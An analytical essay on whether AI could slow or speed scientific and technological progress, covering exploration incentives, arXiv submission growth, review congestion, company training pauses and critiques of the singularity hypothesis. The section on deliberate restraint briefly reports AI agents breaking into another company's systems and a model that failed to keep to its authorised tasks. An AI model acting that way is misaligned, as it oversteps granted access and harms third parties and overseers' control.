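Scientists can neglect better options even when the data are accurate and everyone makes sensible decisions. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple model to explain how. The title refers to the story of someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

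In an illustrative example, five researchers choose from five unexplored projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 20% chance of being worth 50 points and a 20% chance of being worth 100. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth and can switch to the best one. Several researchers can work on the same project without reducing its value.

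If nobody knows anything at the start, the researchers try different projects. They have a 67% chance of finding at least one worth 100 points, and each researcher earns about 110 points on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 50 points. A researcher who tries an unknown project can expect only 30, so she gives up 20 points in the first round. She has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 100, which would earn her 50 extra points in the second round. That is an average gain of only 10 points, less than the 20 she would give up. Every researcher therefore chooses the known project and earns 100 points over the two rounds, and nobody finds anything better.

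If one researcher had explored, she would have given up 20 points, but each of the five would have gained 10, for a total of 50. Greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because each researcher is already making the best choice for herself.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in which groups of people chose from five options. Groups that were shown one option of medium value were 56% less likely to find the best outcome than groups that started with no information, and they earned 5% less. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped.

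The researchers found a similar pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. Among 3,864 diseases, those for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough later than those for which every early candidate had looked poor. Scientists also explored fewer new genes after finding a moderately promising one.

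Diseases might differ in other ways that affect both early and later discoveries. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that scientists tend to study genes shared by humans and mice first, because they are cheaper to study. Whether those genes are important for a particular disease is partly luck, and an analysis based on this luck confirmed the result.

A moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average, or about 14% of the usual time. If every breakthrough depended on the last and took 14% longer, progress would be about 12% slower. A gain in intelligence that sped up the work by more than 14% would outweigh this delay.

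The effect also depends on how people share the benefits of research. It was weaker where competition was stronger, because researchers who arrive late at a known option then earn less from it. An organisation that ran thousands of AI researchers could avoid much of the problem by telling some of them to explore, since it would benefit from whatever any of them found. AI that helps individual scientists is therefore more likely to narrow research than AI directed by a single organisation, unless that organisation is too cautious.

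Research could also spread out too much. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI as a tool that fills gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists explore less. Highly capable AI encourages them to explore more, which leaves knowledge more thinly spread. In the model, this can slow growth even though AI makes scientists more productive. This is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about actual research.

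### Good predictions from bad theories

AI may also steer scientists towards predicting things instead of explaining them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, a 2025 essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, compare this with the old theory that the Sun and planets move around the Earth. Whenever a planet wasn't where the theory predicted, astronomers could add another small circle to its path. The predictions became very accurate, so accuracy alone gave astronomers little reason to prefer a theory with the Sun at the centre, which had the advantage of being much simpler.

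An AI system that predicts well could similarly remove the pressure to replace a bad theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which an AI model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the predictions. A weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands how the AI produced it. But someone planning the first mission to another planet needs to know how gravity affects both planets and spacecraft. Innovation could therefore speed up at first, as people used better predictions, then slow down when the next step required a better theory. AI that could also find better theories would remove the problem.

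### More papers than anyone can check

Other researchers can't build safely on a discovery until somebody has read and checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

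The evidence cited for a slowdown is mixed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from later decades to be about as important as those from the 1910s. This suggests that major discoveries haven't become less important, even though science has become far larger. Some of the other evidence cited, including the decline in disruptive papers, is disputed.

More papers could reduce progress because scientists have limited time to read. When a field produces too many papers to follow, scientists may rely on those that are already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities add to the problem when they judge scientists by how much they publish. A scientist who publishes ten papers on small improvements may get a permanent job ahead of a colleague who spent five years on a difficult idea and published one paper that nobody read.

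The effect depends on the quality of the papers as well as their number. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 papers a year and receive 1,000, of which 100 contain important results. They find all 100. AI then helps scientists write 3,000 papers, of which 150 are important. If the reviewers can't tell which papers are important without checking them, and so check a random third, they will find only about 50 important results. People can then use half as many important results as before, even though scientists have produced 50% more.

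Once reviewers are working at full capacity, the number of good papers they find depends on the share of submissions that are good. More submissions slow progress only if they lower this share, and have no effect if it stays the same.

### What has happened to submissions?

Recent data show a sharp increase in the number of papers. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Carlo Contaldi (2026) analysed submissions to arXiv, a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. The table compares the first nine months of each year with the same months of the year before:

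| Year | Growth in submissions |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.2% |
| 2024 | 18.2% |
| 2025 | 16.6% |
| 2026 | 30.0% |

Submissions grew by an average of 10.0% a year between 1997 and 2022. The faster growth in 2024 and 2025 came from computer science, especially AI research. Submissions in other fields kept growing at about 8% a year until late 2025, even though many scientists were already using chatbots. Between December 2025 and September 2026, however, submissions outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend.

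The change came soon after companies released AI agents that could work for long periods without help. The timing doesn't prove that the agents caused it, but differences between fields make this more plausible. The increase was largest in mathematics, where submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. In particle physics, growth in theoretical papers rose from 4.3% to 21.6%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. We would expect this pattern if AI sped up thinking and writing but not experiments.

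However, the increase did not match how much each field used AI. In the one survey available, mathematicians were the least likely to have adopted a popular AI coding agent, and economists and social scientists were the most likely. Mathematicians may have used other AI tools, or a little AI use may have made a bigger difference in a field that needs no laboratories.

The number of papers with a single author also rose by 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics. Contaldi's own paper has a single author, and an AI model collected and analyzed the data and wrote the first draft under his direction.

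In October 2026, arXiv began to limit each person to two new submissions a month because it was receiving a growing number of thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. The limit may have only a modest effect in mathematics, where about two-thirds of the growth in submissions came from an increase in the number of authors. It will also make submission counts harder to interpret, because a fall after October may be due to the rule rather than a change in the pace of research.

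### Are the extra papers any good?

The number of submissions doesn't show whether their average quality has fallen. Kusumegi and colleagues looked for evidence of a decline in 2.1 million papers and 28,000 peer review reports. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI, it was a sign of a worse one. Reviewers may therefore have lost a quick way to decide which papers deserve attention at a time when they especially need one.

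The study also reported that scientists wrote between 24% and 89% more papers after adopting AI, but these figures are unreliable. The researchers counted a scientist as having adopted AI from the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. Scientists are more likely to be flagged in a month when they post many papers, so they tend to have posted fewer in the months before the first detection. Their output therefore appears to rise after adoption even if AI makes no difference.

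*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) demonstrated the problem by simulating scientists whose output AI did not affect. Their output still appeared to rise. The paper found a similar rise in real data when papers were flagged at random, when they were flagged by neutral keywords, and when they all came from before ChatGPT. This criticism applies to the estimates of output, not the finding about complex writing. Contaldi's analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't try to detect AI in individual papers.

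Errors can do more damage than dull papers, because other scientists may spend years building on them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI. They also cite a review of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. Peer reviewers rarely examine the code behind a paper, so these mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

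### When one person solves too much

Even correct results can slow a field down if too few people understand them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the mathematician William Thurston, who proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and most people left the field.

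Thurston thought they left because his papers were hard to understand and the most famous problems had been solved, which gave newcomers little chance of earning credit. He believed there was more to discover, and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if more people had continued the work.

This is an unusually direct example of exceptional ability holding back later research. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale if it solved the best-known problems in a field and left people with no reason to learn the subject. But the mathematicians who left foliations presumably did useful work elsewhere, so mathematics as a whole lost less than the study of foliations did. An AI system could also keep working on a subject after people had lost interest, or explain its proofs as often as anyone asked, whereas Thurston had limited time and soon moved on to other problems.

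### Could AI check the papers too?

The obvious reply to the congestion argument is that AI can also help review research. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 publications and institutional records and found that AI reviewing was already growing. For example, the major AI conference AAAI-26 ran a large trial of AI reviews. In the example with 3,000 papers, tripling the number that reviewers could check would let them find all 150 important results.

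But writing a review is easier than determining whether a paper is right. Wang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now the main constraint, because validating evidence and judging whether a result is new and sound still take substantial resources. AI will probably reduce reviewers' workload sooner in mathematics, where computers can check formal proofs, than in fields where checking a claim takes another experiment.

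Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect scientific institutions to adapt eventually. They suggest that developers build AI tools that find errors, and that universities stop rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish. A commenter said the essay was about AI like that of July 2025, whereas people who forecast a century of progress in a decade have much more capable systems in mind. AI that was as good at judging research as at producing it might remove the congestion.

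Congestion is also a smaller problem for innovation outside universities. A company that designs a better chip doesn't need a journal to accept it, because customers can test whether the chip is faster. So the number of papers could become almost useless as a measure of progress even if technology barely slowed. Innovation itself is most likely to slow in fields where companies rely on published science and mistakes take years to discover.

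### Choosing to go slower

People who were wiser as well as more capable might decide not to develop every technology as soon as they could. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce danger, which he called differential technological development. For example, a government might fund vaccines and systems for detecting new diseases before it funded tools that would make viruses easier to design.

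Changing the order of inventions doesn't have to reduce their number. If a laboratory moves half its staff from designing viruses to detecting them, it does as much research as before. Bostrom later argued that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, as long as research continues. If he is right, restraint affects when technologies arrive more than which ones arrive.

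Real progress in safety could still show up in official statistics as weak productivity growth. A new medicine adds to economic output when patients buy it, but a warning system that prevents a pandemic adds little beyond its own cost.

Intelligence, in the sense of problem-solving ability, doesn't guarantee caution. The argument works only if greater ability also makes people, or the AI systems they build, better at recognising risks and more willing to act on them.

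AI companies provided a limited example in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

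In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should control how fast it advances. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between them, and international cooperation. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

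These pauses show that AI companies will sometimes accept a delay, but they are weak evidence that smarter research leads to lasting restraint. OpenAI acted after its own systems caused trouble, so it may have been responding to accidents rather than planning ahead. The August pauses were also short. A single two-week pause delays later work by about two weeks, while a two-week pause every year would reduce the average pace by about 4%. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after ending the hold on its largest training run.

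Competition makes longer pauses difficult. If one of five equally large companies stops its research and the others continue, the industry loses at most a fifth of its effort. The company that stopped may also lose customers and staff to its rivals, so it has a strong reason to start again. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

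An agreement between companies would reduce this pressure, and Amodei recognises the need for one in his proposals. But Anthropic committed only to the independent evaluators, the one step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators may find a reason for a company to slow down, but its rivals could still go faster.

### When would a decline last?

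| Argument | What would fall | Conditions for a lasting decline |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer but better inventions | Counts of patents, products and trials | Researchers keep finding ways to skip steps. Technology itself slows only if the inventions don't become valuable enough to make up for their smaller number. |
| Innovation hidden inside machines | Lists of notable inventions | Chroniclers continue to overlook what machines invent. Measured productivity falls too only if economic statistics miss the benefits. |
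| Satisfied needs | Real demand for new technology | People stop wanting better technology as they get richer, and new products don't create new wants. |
| Narrower research | Real progress, especially in fields with little data | Researchers who explore bear the cost while others share the benefit, and faster work in familiar fields doesn't make up for the loss. |
| Congested review | Real progress in fields that rely on published research | The average quality of papers keeps falling, and neither people nor AI can check enough of them or pick out the good ones. |
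| Deliberate restraint | Real progress in technologies that people consider dangerous | All the leading companies and countries keep to the slower pace, and research on other technologies doesn't speed up enough to compensate. |

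## Is a slowdown evidence against the singularity hypothesis?

US productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s even though research effort kept multiplying. Several critics have cited such slowdowns as evidence that no singularity is coming. This is a good argument against the view that progress is already accelerating, but a much weaker one against Good's version of the hypothesis, in which nothing unusual has to happen until a machine surpasses people.

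### A grandmother's lifetime

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared the technological change in his own lifetime with that in his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the first computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to the growth of computing and the contraceptive pill. He had also watched the Moon landings, but little had come of them.

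One reader set out to make the same case but changed his mind and ended up with a long list of inventions that had changed people's lives since about 1957, from pacemakers and MRI scanners to satellite navigation. Lists like these depend on what each person remembers. The mortality figure is more reliable, but no later generation could match that improvement. If child mortality falls by 80%, from 20% to 4%, sixteen more children in every hundred survive. Another 80% fall would save only about three more.

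Nordmann also rejected the chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity that enthusiasts like to show. He attributed the steep rise after 1750 to capitalism, which opened new markets and divided labour more finely, and he didn't count that as technological progress. But if productivity can rise for reasons other than technology, its growth can also slow for other reasons, so his objection weakens the best evidence for a slowdown as well.

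The same reader also pointed out that past acceleration would support the singularity hypothesis but isn't necessary for it.

### Steady progress from exploding resources

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argued that science advances at a constant pace even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

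He illustrated this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that she can make with the effort she has. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but these three figures don't fit one, because the second researcher contributed 61% less than the first and the third only 21% less than the second.

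Chollet then imagined an AI that studies AI and uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. If each discovery is worth a fixed percentage less than the last, their total value has a limit, and so does the AI's speed. Progress then fades towards zero. The model doesn't determine how much the AI gains first, because that depends on the percentage. The total approaches twice the value of the first discovery if each is worth half as much as the one before, and 20 times that value if each is worth 5% less. Chollet accepted that progress could look exponential at the start if there were enough big discoveries to make.

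Chollet's claim that past progress was linear also depends on the units. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks in powers of ten would see the steps from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 as equal. Chollet gives no unit for progress in physics, so his impression of steady progress can't rule out exponential growth.

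Chollet included AI among the fields that had advanced slowly and steadily since the 1950s. Later that year, AlexNet's success in image recognition began a period of much faster progress. But AI companies also used far more computing power each year, so this history supports his view that progress needs rapidly growing resources, though it contradicts his view of the pace.

### The complexity brake

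In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a more specific reason to expect slow progress. They argued that people couldn't write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They also argued that the further scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, which they called the complexity brake. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but rejected Kurzweil's prediction that it would happen by 2045.

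AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument step by step and lists two alternatives to understanding the brain: copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended copying, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. AI companies have mostly taken the second approach, and the complexity of the brain did little to hold them back. The same objection applies to Plebe and Perconti's similar argument.

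Walsh's version of the argument doesn't depend on brains. Even if AI systems keep improving exponentially, the difficulty of the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may grow faster. He also warned against confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at learning tasks. In 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to make every improvement to the learning methods. People no longer make all of these improvements, since the AI agents that METR tested found some themselves.

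### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes the most thorough attack on the hypothesis. He grants that machines may reach human intelligence, but says we would need extraordinary evidence to believe the extraordinary claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He gives four further reasons for doubt, which are that new ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold back progress, growth runs into physical limits, and more computing power brings weak returns.

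His main example of ideas becoming harder to find is medicine. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the problems are hard regardless of who works on them. Even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

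Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. This comparison is misleading for chess because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

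Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing as evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in results. Chalmers considered this the most promising part of his case to attack, and had been mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his original article concentrated on it.

Thorstad makes two objections. First, the example comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many generations of machines. Second, Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than him, but they didn't design computers. If the comparison is about design ability, Turing's achievement suggests that he was far ahead of the average person, so the difference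 was never small. These objections are convincing and remove one of the main arguments for increasing returns, but they don't show that returns diminish quickly enough to prevent an explosion.

Bostrom argued instead from the historical record. He assumed that roughly constant effort had doubled the power of computers every 18 months, and built a model in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since chip research rose 18-fold.

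In the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, the researcher Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get much harder to find. This happens if AI can take over most work and companies can turn extra output into more AI workers. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns weren't decisive. He had listed them as one reason for doubt, and he thought supporters had not produced an argument strong enough to outweigh it.

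Another reply is that the claim may be less extraordinary than it seems. If growth has accelerated over most of history, as Roodman's estimates suggest, further acceleration would only continue the pattern. Thorstad describes the same history as a series of periods of steady growth, each faster than the last. The ancient data are too poor to settle that dispute, so they can't justify either a very low or a high starting probability.

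### Does the acceleration have to last?

Thorstad requires the growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares a shorter acceleration to the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not the kind of break supporters describe. In the discussion under Kruus's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a commenter replied that a few days of explosive growth might be enough. On this view, the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. Thorstad answered that a few sudden leaps could produce such a break, but that supporters would then be giving up the usual argument from repeated self-improvement.

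Kurzweil's use of "singularity" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) favours the commenter. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are very large but finite, and which is hard for outsiders to see past.

Repeated self-improvement can also produce a very large gain even as it slows down. In computer chess, the central estimate of the return to research, r, is 0.83, which is too low for acceleration. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 15% longer than the last. If the first took a month, ten doublings would take about 21 months and make software 1,000 times as efficient. A company could then run 1,000 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, which might change history even if none of them had become more intelligent.

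In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend against Thorstad's objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring important changes within a short time. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against claims of near-limitless growth, and it does not rule out a brief burst of growth with lasting consequences.

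### How likely would a slowdown be either way?

A slowdown is evidence against a given version of the singularity hypothesis only if it is less likely under that version than it would be if no singularity were coming. The probabilities below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

A long slowdown in productivity would be surprising if acceleration had been under way for generations. Mismeasurement or slow adoption of inventions could still cause one, so its probability might be 0.1. If no singularity is coming, harder problems make a slowdown fairly likely, with a probability of perhaps 0.6. On these numbers, someone who began with a 50% belief that acceleration was already under way would lower it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%.

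If acceleration begins only after greater-than-human intelligence exists, people with ordinary minds will face harder and harder problems until then, just as they would if no singularity were coming. A slowdown is then almost as likely as it would be without a singularity, with a probability of, say, 0.5. Someone who gave this version a 50% chance should lower that only to about 45% after seeing a slowdown.

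The effect is clearer when someone considers all three possibilities together:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of a slowdown | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is already under way | 20% | 0.1 | 4.3% |
| Acceleration begins after greater-than-human intelligence | 40% | 0.5 | 43.5% |
| No singularity | 40% | 0.6 | 52.2% |

Total belief in some kind of singularity falls from 60% to 48%. But belief in a later acceleration rises slightly, because the slowdown is such strong evidence against the claim that acceleration has already begun.

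The answer depends on the inputs. If Kurzweil's supporters could show that official statistics miss much of modern progress, 0.1 might become 0.3, and a 50% belief that an acceleration is already under way would fall to 33% instead of 14%. Nordmann's memories, Chollet's impression of physics and the productivity figures partly describe the same history, so it would be a mistake to count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent, with the same probabilities for each, would push that 50% belief below 0.5%.

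Whether a slowdown counts as evidence also depends on when the acceleration supposedly began. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's claim of June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and a similar remark by Elon Musk from that February. A slowdown in the 1970s is not evidence against a takeoff that began in 2025, and only later data can test that claim.

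### What the slowdown reveals about β

The slowdown matters to Good's version indirectly, through the fishing-out effect, β. If β is high, ordinary researchers slow down sooner, and a feedback loop between AI and AI research is also less likely to accelerate. Evidence of a high β should therefore lower confidence in an intelligence explosion, which is why the illustrative probability was 0.5 rather than 0.6.

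However, the fall in growth contributes little to the estimate of β for the US economy. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. If growth had not slowed, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. With the same average growth in total factor productivity (TFP), β would then be about 2.9 instead of 3.4, and r would be about 0.35 instead of 0.29, both far below 1. The slowdown that critics emphasise is therefore a smaller part of the evidence than the increase in research needed to keep technology growing.

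Estimates for single technologies suggest the opposite. The β for computer chip density is 0.2, which makes r about 5, and most central estimates of r for software are slightly above 1. Part of the gap arises because chip density and TFP are measured in different units. TFP also averages over the whole economy, including work such as building and nursing that has changed slowly. And researchers tend to study chips and software because these technologies have improved quickly, so their β may be unusually low.

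The β values for software and chips are more relevant to whether an intelligence explosion would accelerate, because it would start in software and perhaps continue in chips. The economy's β is a better guide to how much other technology would gain. Suppose AI increased the total amount of research ever done about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, without meeting any bottlenecks. Software efficiency, with r at 1.2, would double 24 times, while TFP, with r at 0.3, would double only six times. Six doublings would still be a 64-fold rise, which would take more than 300 years at 1.25% a year.

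The growing difficulty of finding new ideas may also hold back automated research less than it held back past research. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating research tasks offsets part of this effect.

But the software estimates are fragile. In the discussion under *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter pointed out that the draft gave an r of 1.51 for programs that solve a standard type of planning problem, while the median in the original study was 1.077. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the 1.66 from a simpler method in the same study. The commenter also doubted that thousands of copies of one AI researcher would contribute as much as thousands of different people, because the copies would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini thought copies of an excellent researcher might do better than new recruits, since a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker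 candidates.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

If the singularity hypothesis can survive both a slowdown and an acceleration, a critic may reasonably ask whether it says anything. As a family of claims, it says very little about the present. The individual versions say more, and for most of them we can name observations that would count against them:

| Version | What would count against it | Record so far |
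|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | The growth rate of technology falls for several decades | Productivity growth has mostly been slower since the early 1970s |
| A takeoff that began in 2025 | AI progress returns to its earlier pace while companies keep investing | Progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast, by METR's estimate |
| Vinge | Hardware levels off because engineers can't automate its design, or 2030 passes without greater-than-human intelligence | Undecided |
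| Good | Machines surpass people at designing machines, but each generation improves less on the last | No such machine exists yet |
| Chalmers | Decades pass after human-level AI without superintelligence, and nothing has prevented it | Undecided |
| Intelligence explosion, strong claim | Each improvement leads to fewer than one more of similar size | Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1 |
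| Event horizon, strong claim | Nothing about pace, since it makes no prediction | Untestable in this respect |

Chalmers's exception for defeaters could make his version of the hypothesis impossible to refute, because a supporter could always blame a failed prediction on a war, a ban or a lack of motivation. To keep the test fair, supporters would have to say in advance which events would count as defeaters.

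Predictions without a deadline cause a similar problem. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, also commenting on Harris's *Summary*, suggested defining the singularity as a more than tenfold rise in economic output within a decade, or growth of about 26% a year. Such growth would be easy to recognise, but if nobody says which decade, its absence in this one proves nothing. Suppose a supporter gives an 80% probability to acceleration within five years of AI taking over AI research, and a sceptic gives it 5%. If five years pass without acceleration, a 50% belief in the explosion should fall to about 17%.

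Sceptics face the same demand. In that discussion, a commenter asked Thorstad what evidence would convince him, short of an intelligence explosion itself. Tadepalli's definition of a software explosion suggests an answer, since it requires AI progress to keep raising its own growth rate without extra people or computing power. AI companies keep adding both, so an observer would first have to subtract the progress due to these additions. If the growth rate still rose through several successive doublings of efficiency, and not just in a single jump, sceptics should take that as strong evidence.
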